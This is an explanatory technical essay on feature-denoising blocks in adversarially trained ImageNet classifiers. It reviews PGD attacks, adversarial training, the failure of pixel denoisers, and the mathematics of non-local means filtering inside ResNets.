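# Feature-denoising blocks in adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers

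## Adversarial training on ImageNet and the state of defences in 2018

Feature denoising is a method for making image classifiers more resistant to adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has changed slightly to cause a misclassification. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), by Xie, Wu and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and Facebook AI Research, introduced the method. They inserted small filtering blocks into a standard convolutional network and trained the whole network on attacked images. Their model won the defence track of a 2018 competition, and they reported that the blocks raised accuracy under attack by about three percentage points. The network without the blocks was already far more robust than earlier defences, so it is an open question how much the blocks add to what the training achieves alone.

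The experiments use ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, with a further 50,000 images for validation.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they showed that an imperceptible but carefully chosen change to an image could alter a network's prediction almost at will. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed an explanation based on the weighted sums that networks compute from their inputs. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The total change therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input moves by only ε, and a 224×224 colour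 image has 150,528 inputs. Random noise of the same size does much less damage because its contributions mostly cancel.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. On the usual 0–255 scale, ε = 16 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 16; many papers write this as 16/255. Such a limit makes experiments comparable, but Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) acknowledge in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that it is a simplification, and they expect real attackers to make changes that no simple bound describes well.

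Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can compute gradients through the defended model to work out how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model but can still succeed, because adversarial examples transfer. An image that one network misclassifies often causes errors in another network with a different architecture or training data.

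The attacker's goal matters just as much when interpreting the numbers. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a random-targeted attack pushes the image towards one wrong class drawn at random. ImageNet researchers in 2018 mostly reported random-targeted attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain that the dataset contains many near-identical classes, so an untargeted attack can succeed through a minor error such as turning a German shepherd into a Doberman. They also point out that resisting a push towards one random class is easier than resisting every possible error, so a defence that holds against random-targeted attacks may still fail against untargeted ones.

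Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. Under a random-targeted attack, an image labelled as neither its true class nor the target class still counts as an error. The figure means little without the attack and the budget, and it is only an upper bound on accuracy against the strongest attack within that budget, because a better attack may succeed on images where this one failed.

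### Projected gradient descent and the min-max objective

Goodfellow and colleagues turned their explanation into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the image, keeps only the sign for each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each step is

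$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x is the clean image, xᵗ the attacked image after t steps, y the true label, θ the network's weights, L the loss, α the step size and S the set of allowed perturbations. The projection Π adjusts the image so that its perturbation stays in S. For a per-pixel limit ε, this means clipping every value to within ε of its original. The attack usually starts from x plus a random perturbation in S. A targeted version replaces y with the target class and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for that class.

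The number and size of the steps both limit what PGD can find. With α = 1 and ε = 16, a pixel that starts at its clean value needs 16 steps to reach the edge of the budget, and many more if the gradient keeps changing direction.

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

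The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation δ that maximises the current network's loss on a given image. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss on these worst-case images over the data distribution D. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates the solution for each batch. The optimiser then updates the weights as if the attacked images were ordinary training data.

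This works only if PGD finds something close to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues checked by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around single images in two small datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at many different perturbations but with very similar loss values. From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients alone. Their evidence was empirical and did not rule out isolated, much worse perturbations that gradient methods rarely reach.

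Each PGD step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient, the same two passes as an ordinary weight update. Adversarial training with n attack steps per batch therefore takes about n + 1 times as much computation as standard training (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, *Adversarial Training for Free!*, 2019). This was close to prohibitive on ImageNet in 2018. *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018) estimated that a single training run would take more than 1,500 days on one GPU. Kannan and colleagues used 53 GPUs, and their training still took about six days.

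### Residual networks

Xie and colleagues added their blocks to a ResNet, the architecture that He and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Like any convolutional network, a ResNet turns an image into a series of feature maps, which are grids of activations computed by its layers. A feature map has a value for every channel at each position. Each channel responds to some visual pattern, so the values at a position describe what the network has detected in that part of the image.

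After an initial convolution and a pooling step, a ResNet has four stages, which Xie and colleagues call res2 to res5. Each stage after the first halves the grid's height and width and doubles the number of channels. For a 224×224 image, res2 in the deeper versions produces a 56×56 grid with 256 channels, and res5 produces a 7×7 grid with 2,048. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 are named for their number of layers.

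Each stage is a stack of residual blocks. A block computes a function F of its input x and outputs x + F(x). The shortcut that adds x is called the residual connection, and it lets a block leave its input nearly unchanged by keeping F small. In the deeper ResNets, F consists of a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution and another 1×1 convolution. A 1×1 convolution replaces the channel vector at each position with weighted combinations of its channels, using the same weights at every position, so it mixes channels without mixing positions.

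### ImageNet defences from 2016 to 2018

In 2018, ImageNet defences were usually tested with a random-targeted attack at ε = 16. Researchers now usually test at ε = 4 with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes untargeted and targeted versions of PGD and a black-box search. On the newer test, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists robust accuracies from 42.2% for a ResNet-101 to 62.3% for Swin-L, a much larger transformer. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a mean of 46.7% across 30 public models, with accuracy on clean images about 8.5 points below that of the same architectures after standard training. Percentages from the two periods are not directly comparable, because the 2018 test gave the attacker a budget four times larger but a much narrower goal.

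Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, were the first to apply adversarial training to ImageNet. To limit computation, they used a one-step attack aimed at the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, and they attacked half the images in each batch. Against the same one-step attack at ε = 16, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than one point. Against an iterative version of the attack at the same ε, the trained network scored only 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks and saw no benefit.

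They also found that when the one-step attack used the true label, the trained network could become more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. They argued that one-step perturbations are so regular that the network can learn to infer the label from them, and named this effect label leaking. It was an early sign that high accuracy against the training attack can come from something other than robustness. One-step training eventually became workable when Wong and Rice (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, started the step from a random point and reached 43% robust accuracy against PGD on ImageNet, though at the far smaller budget of ε = 2.

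Kannan and colleagues returned to the problem in March 2018 with multi-step PGD. They trained an Inception-v3 network on a mixture of clean images and images under a targeted attack, and it reached 3.9% robust accuracy under targeted attacks of up to 10 steps at ε = 16. They then added adversarial logit pairing (ALP), a loss term that penalises the squared distance between the logits (the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities) for a clean image and those for its attacked copy. The term was meant to train the network to treat the two as the same picture, which a shared class label does not convey. With ALP, robust accuracy under the same attacks rose to 27.9%, which became the benchmark for later ImageNet defences.

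In July 2018, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye tested the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released, in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). Accuracy dropped sharply when they ran the released evaluation code with 100 PGD steps instead of the default 20. Their own version of PGD, run for up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6% under a random-targeted attack at ε = 16, and the model predicted the target class 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

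Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that the numbers in their paper came from other models, which they had not released. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) add in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that the released ImageNet model had been trained to classify using clean images only, whereas the ALP paper mainly recommended combining the pairing term with adversarial training. The re-evaluation therefore did not test the exact network behind the 27.9%, but it did show that an evaluation with 10 or 20 attack steps could miss almost all successful attacks.

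The ALP case is an example of gradient obfuscation, where adversarial examples still exist within the budget but the gradient no longer leads an attack to them. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that the ALP model's loss surface was sometimes bumpier than an undefended network's, with lower loss close to the original image. PGD still found adversarial examples, but it needed more steps.

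Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of those completely and one in part. Some of the defences used operations with no useful derivative, some added randomness, and others chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Denoising images before they reach the classifier was one of the approaches that failed. An attacker can run the denoiser normally on the forward pass and treat it as having no effect on the backward pass, which gives a gradient good enough to attack with. Xie and colleagues were aware of this and stressed that their own filters are differentiable.

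A bumpy loss surface can also come from adversarial training itself if the training attack is too weak. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction within the perturbation budget, using CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. The departure was around 10 after training with one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 after training with four or more. The risk of using too few steps helps to explain why the ImageNet defences of the time needed so much compute.

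Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of gradient obfuscation, such as one-step attacks doing better than iterative ones, or black-box attacks doing better than white-box ones. The signs are useful, but they said the list might not cover every case, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) later criticised treating it as a conclusive test.

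PGD adversarial training was the main defence to survive this scrutiny, with 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 after Athalye and colleagues tried to break it. Training a standard architecture on PGD-perturbed images, with no added defensive module, therefore became the natural baseline for new defences. Mosbach and colleagues compared ALP with this baseline on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the dataset, using random-targeted PGD at ε = 16 with 400 steps and 100 random restarts. They found that most of ALP's benefit disappeared when the baseline was stronger. The pairing term raised robust accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5% when half of each training batch was clean, but only from 16.3% to 16.5% when every training image was adversarial. In the latter case, accuracy on clean images also fell from 41.2% to 37.0%.

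## The claim that adversarial perturbations become noise in feature maps

The perturbation budget limits how much an attack can change each pixel, but it doesn't directly limit how much the activations in later layers can change. Xie and colleagues argue that the perturbation grows from layer to layer, until activations appear in parts of the feature map where the image has no relevant content. These spurious activations can outweigh those from the real object, so the network predicts the wrong class. If they are right, filtering the feature maps partway through the network should help, and they designed their blocks to do this.

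### Feature maps of clean and attacked images

The first evidence is a visual comparison of feature maps. Xie and colleagues ran photographs and copies attacked with PGD at ε = 16 through a ResNet-50 trained only on clean images, then compared the same channel of a res3 block, near the middle of the network. In one example, the network labels the attacked photograph of a digital clock as a space heater. The map for the clean photograph is active mainly around informative content, while the map for the attacked copy also has activations scattered across irrelevant regions. The other published pairs show the same pattern.

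Calling these activations noise depends on the assumption, stated by Xie and colleagues, that a strong activation indicates meaningful content in that part of the image. The maps come from a single depth, so they cannot show whether the noise grows across layers. Xie and colleagues cite two earlier papers for that claim. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested filters on input images and did not measure feature maps. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured them to find out why a denoiser that cleaned images well had failed to restore accuracy.

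### Error amplification across layers

Liao and colleagues defined the perturbation level at layer l as

$$E_l(x_p, x) = \frac{\lVert f_l(x_p) - f_l(x)\rVert_1}{\lVert f_l(x)\rVert_1}$$

Here x is the clean image, x_p is the perturbed version, and f_l is the activations at layer l. The norm adds up absolute values, so a level of 0.5 means the total change is half as large as the total clean activation. They averaged this level over 30 randomly chosen images attacked at ε = 16, using a normally trained Inception-v3, and compared the result with Gaussian noise. By the top layer, the adversarial perturbation was much larger than the random one. They called the growth of the adversarial perturbation through the layers the error amplification effect.

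The denoisers were small networks placed in front of the classifier. The first two learned to reproduce the pixels of the clean image. One was a plain autoencoder, which compresses the image and reconstructs it, and the other was a U-Net, which adds shortcuts that preserve fine detail. At ε = 16, the U-Net cut the average distance from the clean image from 0.0437 to 0.0164, yet accuracy was 13.8%, slightly below the undefended classifier's 14.4%. The autoencoder removed far less of the noise, leaving a distance of 0.0360, but accuracy rose to 36.7%. The U-Net failed because the small perturbation it left behind grew with depth. In the layer measurements, it was almost as large at the top layer as the original attack's.

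Liao and colleagues then trained the same U-Net to match the classifier's logits for the clean image rather than the clean image's pixels. Accuracy on the same attacked images rose to 69.2%, even though the denoised images were further from the clean ones than the attacked images were. The amplification is therefore real, at least in a normally trained network, but the amount of noise a filter removes poorly predicts how well it protects the classifier. Protection depends on whether the remaining noise lies in directions that later layers amplify.

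### Optimised perturbations and random noise

Averaging filters work well on random noise because independent errors partly cancel. PGD computes an attacker's changes jointly to push the loss in one direction, so the changes are not independent and can form patterns that survive the averaging.

Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, tested an unrealistically good denoiser. They attacked 10,000 ImageNet validation images using a ResNet-152 without adversarial training. Since they knew the exact perturbation, they could remove a random share of it without damaging the image. Under a one-step attack at ε = 8, removing half of the perturbation barely changed the accuracy. Removing 80% raised it only from 11% to 17%, while accuracy on clean images was 79%. Adding Gaussian noise to clean images had no obvious effect.

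They found something similar in feature space, using the features of a separate autoencoder. Cancelling 75% of the change PGD caused in those features restored accuracy to only about 48%, even though the attacks were not adapted to the denoising. However, the classifier had not been trained with a filter, so the results apply more to denoising added to an already trained classifier than to a network trained with the filter inside it.

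### Why pixel filters failed against white-box attackers

Guo and colleagues expected simple filters to be weak. They noted that an attacker can compute gradients through a median filter, and they placed non-local means among the weaker choices for cleaning images. (Laurens van der Maaten co-authored both this paper and the feature-denoising paper, where non-local means was the best filter.) They preferred two methods that are random and hard to compute gradients through. Total variation minimisation keeps a random subset of pixels and reconstructs the simplest image that fits them. Image quilting rebuilds the image from a library of clean patches.

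Guo and colleagues assumed in their tests that the attacker did not know about the transformation. Athalye and colleagues dropped this assumption. To handle the randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, again ignoring the transformation on the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues had considered, and every targeted attack succeeded.

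Liao and colleagues' denoiser won a 2017 defence competition, but it was easier to break because it was an ordinary differentiable network. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran unmodified PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. This reduced accuracy to 0% at ε = 4, a quarter of the budget in the 69.2% result. Liao and colleagues had described their tests as white-box, but the attacks used gradients from classifiers without the denoiser. They acknowledged in a footnote that the established term for such attacks was "oblivious".

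Putting a filter in front of a normally trained classifier leaves the classifier as sensitive to perturbations as before. An attacker can use gradients through the whole system to find a perturbation that is still harmful after filtering.

Moving the filter from pixels to features does not remove this problem, because PGD can still compute gradients through the denoising blocks, as it does in Xie and colleagues' white-box tests. They therefore use end-to-end adversarial training, in which PGD attacks the complete network, including the blocks, and the weights adapt to perturbations made to get past the filters. Training all layers together also lets each block adjust to changes in the noise that earlier layers pass on. Xie and colleagues claim that this removes only part of the attacker's noise. Accuracy under white-box attack still rose when they added the blocks, so they concluded that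 feature denoising, unlike pixel denoising, makes networks harder to fool.

That contrast mixes the effect of the filter's position with the effect of training, because the feature filters were adversarially trained and most of the broken pixel defences were not. Xie and colleagues could have separated the two effects by training a pixel filter end to end in the same way, but they did not. The closest evidence comes from Athalye and colleagues' tests of PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move an image back towards the distribution of natural images. On CIFAR-10, combining PixelDefend with adversarial training gave no more robustness than the adversarially trained classifier alone. This is a single method on small images, but it fits the view that training accounts for most of the robustness.

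### What the before-and-after maps leave open

Xie and colleagues also published feature maps from just before and after the filter in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with denoising blocks. The input images are again adversarially perturbed at ε = 16. Filtering removes much of the scattered activation, and what remains is concentrated on visually meaningful content.

The filter visibly reduces noise in these examples, but they are weak evidence that it causes the robustness. The "after" maps show the filter's output before the block applies a 1×1 convolution and adds the unfiltered input back, so the next layer does not receive the filtered map by itself. The examples also omit the corresponding maps for clean images, which would show how much useful signal the filter removed along with the noise.

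A more serious gap is that none of the published maps come from an adversarially trained network without denoising blocks. Adversarial training alone might have removed much of the noise. A network trained with filters might also tolerate more noise in front of them, since the filters will reduce it. In that case, the difference between the maps before and after filtering would overstate the benefit.

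### Later measurements of feature distortion

Xie and colleagues acknowledged that they could see the noise but could not easily compare its level between networks, because adding a block and training end to end tends to change the magnitude and distribution of all features. Raw measurements can therefore mislead. In a network with ReLU activations, for example, halving the output of one layer and doubling the weights that receive it leaves every prediction the same but halves the measured distortion in that layer. Dividing the distortion by the clean activations, as Liao and colleagues did, corrects for this rescaling, but not for changes in which features the later layers use.

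Later work suggests that adversarial training alone brings the features of clean and attacked images much closer together. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) sampled feature vectors from 1,000 images at four depths of a ResNet-50 and projected them into two dimensions. In the normally trained network, the clean and attacked vectors already differed after the first stage and hardly overlapped after the fourth, which is consistent with the idea that the perturbation's effect grows across layers. After adversarial training, the two distributions matched closely, including many of their individual peaks. Such projections do not preserve distances reliably, but *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) reached the same conclusion using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score unaffected by uniform rescaling.

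Attacks still succeed against adversarially trained networks, and Siddiqui and Breuel infer that they probably do so by turning one normal-looking feature vector into another. If so, a filter that targets unusual activations would have little to remove, which weakens the case for using one in such a network. However, their networks had no denoising blocks and their ImageNet training used ε = 4, so the result does not contradict the noisy maps that Xie and colleagues saw at ε = 16.

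Lower distortion does not guarantee robustness either. *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (2018) compared normalised features and found less distortion after training on one-step attacks, but the two trained networks had only 6.1% and 10.4% accuracy under PGD. *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2019) measured both distortion and robust accuracy. Its distortion score is the average absolute change in a feature under attack, not corrected for scale. The results below are for a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 under 40-step white-box PGD, with ε at about 8.

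| Training method | Feature distortion | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 0.077 | 13.79% |
| Standard, with feature pruning | 0.037 | 14.30% |
| Adversarial | 0.050 | 49.85% |
| Adversarial, Bayesian network | 0.267 | 51.87% |
| Adversarial, with distortion penalty | 0.024 | 51.52% |

Pruning, which removes features from the network, halved the distortion of the standard network but left it almost as vulnerable. The Bayesian network, which learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value, had by far the highest distortion and the best robust accuracy of the five.

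A defence that acts on features may still add some robustness. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) found in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* that the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks remain highly sensitive to small perturbations. They improved robust accuracy by fine-tuning the networks to resist perturbations at those layers. However, an attacker who can only change pixels may not be able to produce every hidden-layer perturbation that fools the network.

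Madaan and colleagues added the distortion penalty in the table to the same adversarial training, so the result is a more direct test of whether cleaner features help. The penalty cut distortion by about half and raised robust accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose by 2.3 points on MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR-100. Reducing feature distortion can therefore improve on adversarial training alone, but these gains were small compared with the 36 points that adversarial training itself had added on CIFAR-10.

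## How the non-local means denoising block works

Madaan and colleagues made features cleaner by adding a penalty to the training loss, while Xie and colleagues changed the architecture. Their denoising block filters a feature map and passes a combination of the filtered and unfiltered maps to the next layer. The most successful version adapts non-local means, a method for removing random noise from photographs.

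### Non-local means on photographs

Most denoising methods average pixels in some way. Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces noise, but it also blurs edges and texture, because neighbours often belong to different things. Buades, Coll and Morel (2005), in *A non-local algorithm for image denoising*, proposed averaging pixels that have similar surroundings, wherever they lie in the image. A pixel on a straight edge, for example, can draw on other pixels all along that edge. For pixel i of a noisy image v, the filtered value is

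$$NL[v](i) = \sum_j w(i,j)\,v(j), \qquad w(i,j) = \frac{1}{Z(i)}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v(N_i) - v(N_j)\rVert^2}{h^2}\right)$$

Here N_i is a square patch centred on pixel i, and the norm is a Euclidean distance that emphasises pixels near the centre of the patch. The parameter h sets how quickly the weight falls as the patches become less alike, and Z(i) makes the weights sum to 1. Buades and colleagues used 7×7 patches and, to save time, searched for similar patches only within a 21×21 window.

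Non-local means compares patches rather than single pixels because two pixels can have the same grey level by chance. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel with variance σ², it adds the same amount, 2σ², to the expected squared distance between any two patches, so the patches that were most similar before the noise tend to remain the most similar. On a standard test photograph with added Gaussian noise, non-local means left a mean squared error of 68, compared with 110 to 129 for four other filters.

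This reasoning does not apply to PGD, because its pixel changes are not independent. An attacker who can compute gradients through the filter can also change which parts of the image look alike.

### The two weightings

Wang, Girshick and colleagues (2017), in *Non-local Neural Networks*, turned the idea into a layer for neural networks. They wanted distant parts of a video to interact in a single step, which ordinary convolutions can do only through many layers. Their general formula is

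$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_j f(x_i, x_j)\,g(x_j)$$

where x_i is the channel vector at position i, f gives a single number for each pair of positions, C normalises the result, and g is a learned linear map. On Kinetics, a dataset of human actions, adding one such layer to a ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 71.8% to between 72.5% and 72.9%, depending on the choice of f. Wang and colleagues concluded that the exact form of f mattered little.

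Kaiming He co-authored both this paper and the feature-denoising paper, which keeps the formula but drops g:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)\,x_j$$

The sum runs over all positions in the feature map. Xie and colleagues tried two versions of f.

The Gaussian version sets

$$f(x_i, x_j) = \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\theta(x_i)^{\top}\phi(x_j)\right), \qquad C(x) = \sum_j f(x_i, x_j)$$

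The embeddings θ and φ are learned 1×1 convolutions, and d is the number of channels. The softmax function divides each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. Self-attention in transformers computes its weights in the same way.

The dot-product version sets f(x_i, x_j) = x_iᵀx_j and C(x) = N, the number of positions. Its weights do not generally sum to 1. Xie and colleagues found that the Gaussian version needed embeddings but the dot-product version worked well without them, so the dot-product filter has no learned parameters.

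In both versions, Xie and colleagues average x_j itself. Ordinary self-attention first passes each x_j through another learned map (g above), so the averaged vectors can have entirely new channels. In the denoising block, channel k of the output is a weighted sum of channel k at different positions, so a channel that responds to fur before the filter still does so after it, and its maps before and after the filter can be compared directly. The 1×1 convolution later mixes the channels using learned weights.

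The filter also departs from the original non-local means. It compares single positions rather than patches, although each position in a deep feature map already summarises a sizeable region of the image. It also uses dot products in place of Euclidean distances, which Wang and colleagues preferred because deep-learning software handles them more easily. The two measures are related by

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = \lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2 - 2a^{\top}b$$

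Unembedded dot products rank positions by how closely their feature vectors match only when all the vectors have the same length. Otherwise, they can favour a position with strong activations over a closer match. This is a drawback in a filter meant to suppress spurious activations, because those may also be strong.

The Gaussian weights may also depend less on position i than you would expect from the formula. *Region-based Non-local Operation for Video Classification* (2020) found that the attention maps of the original non-local layer were almost the same for every reference position. If that happened in a denoising block, the block would compute nearly the same average for every position and add nearly the same vector everywhere, instead of cleaning each position separately. Xie and colleagues did not publish their attention weights, but their filtered maps show activations concentrated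 on objects, whereas identical weights would produce a flat map. Unless the images exaggerate tiny differences, the weights in those examples must have varied with position.

### From the block's input to its output

The block treats the 56×56 feature map at the end of res2 as a matrix X with 3,136 rows, one for each position, and 256 columns, one for each channel. The dot-product version then works as follows:

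1. Multiply X by its transpose to get a 3,136×3,136 matrix with one weight for every pair of positions.
2. Divide the weights by N = 3,136.
3. Multiply the result by X to get the filtered map, which again has 3,136 rows and 256 columns.
4. Apply a 1×1 convolution with weight matrix W to each row.
5. Add the original X.

The Gaussian version computes the first product from the embedded features and replaces the division with a softmax over each row. In both cases the output at position i is

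$$z_i = x_i + W y_i$$

The output has the same shape as the input, so the rest of the network needs no changes.

Only the filter removes noise. Because it can also suppress signal, Xie and colleagues added the residual connection, which preserves the original features, and the learned matrix W, which sets the balance between removing noise and keeping signal. Wang and colleagues had used the same arrangement so that they could insert their block into a trained network. They initialised the Wy_i term to zero, so adding the block did not change the network's predictions at first.

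One consequence is that the noise in x_i always reaches the output unless Wy_i happens to cancel it.

### A one-channel example

Suppose a feature map has one channel and four positions, with values x = (0, 0, 0, 1), and the embeddings leave the values unchanged. In the Gaussian version, each of the first three positions gives all four positions the weight e⁰ = 1, so its output is the mean, 0.25. The fourth position gives each zero a weight of 1 and itself a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.72, so its output is 2.72/5.72 ≈ 0.48.

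In the dot-product version, the first three positions have zero weights and stay at zero. The fourth has a weight of 1 for itself, and dividing by N = 4 gives 0.25.

The table adds a second input, in which the activation appears twice. It also adds a third filter, which uses the squared Euclidean distance between values, just as the original non-local means uses that distance between patches.

| Filter | Output for (0, 0, 0, 1) | Output for (0, 0, 1, 1) |
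|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, dot-product similarity | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.48) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.73, 0.73) |
| Gaussian, Euclidean distance | (0.11, 0.11, 0.11, 0.48) | (0.27, 0.27, 0.73, 0.73) |
| Dot product | (0, 0, 0, 0.25) | (0, 0, 0.50, 0.50) |

Both of Xie and colleagues' filters weaken the single 1. The Gaussian version roughly halves it and spreads some of it to every other position, while the dot-product version cuts it to a quarter and spreads none of it. Each filter has the same effect whether the 1 is a spurious spike or a real signal, such as the only response to a small object, because the values are identical in both cases.

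The filters preserve more of an activation when it is repeated. An activation that appears twice keeps 73% of its height in the Gaussian version and 50% in the dot-product version, compared with 48% and 25% for an isolated one. The filters should therefore help when real features cover many positions and spurious ones are isolated. It is less clear whether they help against noise that appears in many places at once, like the scattered activations Xie and colleagues observed.

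The height of the spike matters too. In a 56×56 map that is otherwise zero, the Gaussian version reduces a spike of height 2 to 0.03, but a spike of height 3 only to 2.16, because the exponential gives the taller spike more weight on itself than on the other 3,135 positions combined. Learned embeddings would change the height at which this happens, but an attacker who can produce a strong enough activation may still get it through the filter.

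With one channel, W is a single number w, and after the final addition the dot-product block turns the isolated 1 into 1 + 0.25w and each repeated 1 into 1 + 0.5w. A positive w therefore strengthens the repeated activations more than the isolated one. Removing the isolated spike would take w = −4, which would also turn each repeated activation from 1 into −1. The block is therefore more likely to help by strengthening common features relative to rare ones than by deleting spikes.

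### The dot-product filter as an image-dependent 1×1 convolution

The dot-product version has a simpler form that makes its behaviour easier to see. Since x_iᵀx_j is a single number, it can move to the other side of x_j:

$$(x_i^{\top}x_j)\,x_j = x_j\,(x_j^{\top}x_i) = (x_j x_j^{\top})\,x_i$$

Averaging over j gives

$$y_i = M x_i, \qquad M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j x_j x_j^{\top}$$

M is a square matrix with one row and one column per channel. It depends on the whole image but is the same at every position, so the filter is a 1×1 convolution whose weights come from the image instead of from training. In the one-channel example, M is the single number 0.25.

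M is symmetric, so it has a set of perpendicular directions v_k in channel space, its eigenvectors, that it stretches or shrinks without rotating. The scaling factor for each direction is

$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j (v_k^{\top}x_j)^2$$

The filter multiplies the component of x_i along each direction v_k by the mean squared activation along v_k, which is the energy of that direction in the image. For example, if three positions hold the vector (1, 0) and a fourth holds (0, 1), the filter multiplies the first channel by 0.75 and the second by 0.25.

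The values averaged in channel k come only from channel k, so channels keep their meaning even though M usually mixes them. The mixing comes from the weights x_iᵀx_j, which depend on every channel.

The filter also ignores the layout of the image. Rearranging the positions leaves M unchanged, so activations scattered across the background count as much as the same activations gathered in one object. The dot-product filter therefore has no information about which regions are relevant, although Xie and colleagues describe spurious activations as appearing in irrelevant regions. It weakens channel patterns that carry little energy in the image as a whole. This suppresses noise that is weak or points in many different directions, but it also suppresses a small object in front of a large, uniform background. An attacker can protect a perturbation by repeating the same pattern in many places.

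Ignoring normalisation layers, the whole block becomes

$$z_i = (I + WM)\,x_i$$

where I is the identity matrix. Xie and colleagues also trained a control, the null block, which keeps the 1×1 convolution and the residual connection but has no filter. Its output is (I + W)x_i. The two blocks have the same number of learned parameters. If M were an invertible matrix that never changed from image to image, training could absorb it into W, and the blocks could compute exactly the same functions. The only thing the dot-product filter adds is therefore that M varies with the image, which makes the null block a well-matched control. It is a slightly less exact control for the Gaussian version, which also has the embedding parameters.

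The Gaussian version has no exact equivalent, because its weights are exponentials. When the exponents are small, though, replacing eˢ with 1 + s gives a close relative. With identity embeddings, and leaving out the 1/√d factor,

$$y_i \approx \bar{x} + \Sigma x_i$$

where x̄ is the mean channel vector of the image and Σ is the covariance matrix of its channel vectors. For (0, 0, 0, 1), the approximation gives 0.25 for the zeros and 0.44 for the spike, close to the exact 0.25 and 0.48. The Gaussian filter thus adds the same image-wide average everywhere and then emphasises the directions in which the features vary most. Xie and colleagues found it only marginally more accurate than the dot-product version, which fits with the two doing similar things.

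### Placement and cost

By default, Xie and colleagues added four denoising blocks to a ResNet, one after the last residual block of each stage from res2 to res5. Wang and colleagues had placed their non-local layers just before the last residual block of a stage. They tested one layer at a time on video and measured 72.7% to 72.9% accuracy for res2, res3 and res4, but 72.3% for res5. They suggested that res5's 7×7 grid may be too coarse to provide precise spatial information.

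In Xie and colleagues' design, the dot-product version of the res5 block has another limitation. After res5, a ResNet averages the feature map over all positions and classifies the image from the resulting vector. Since M is the same at every position, applying it before averaging gives the same result as applying it afterward. The block can therefore rebalance the averaged features, but it cannot denoise individual positions before they are combined.

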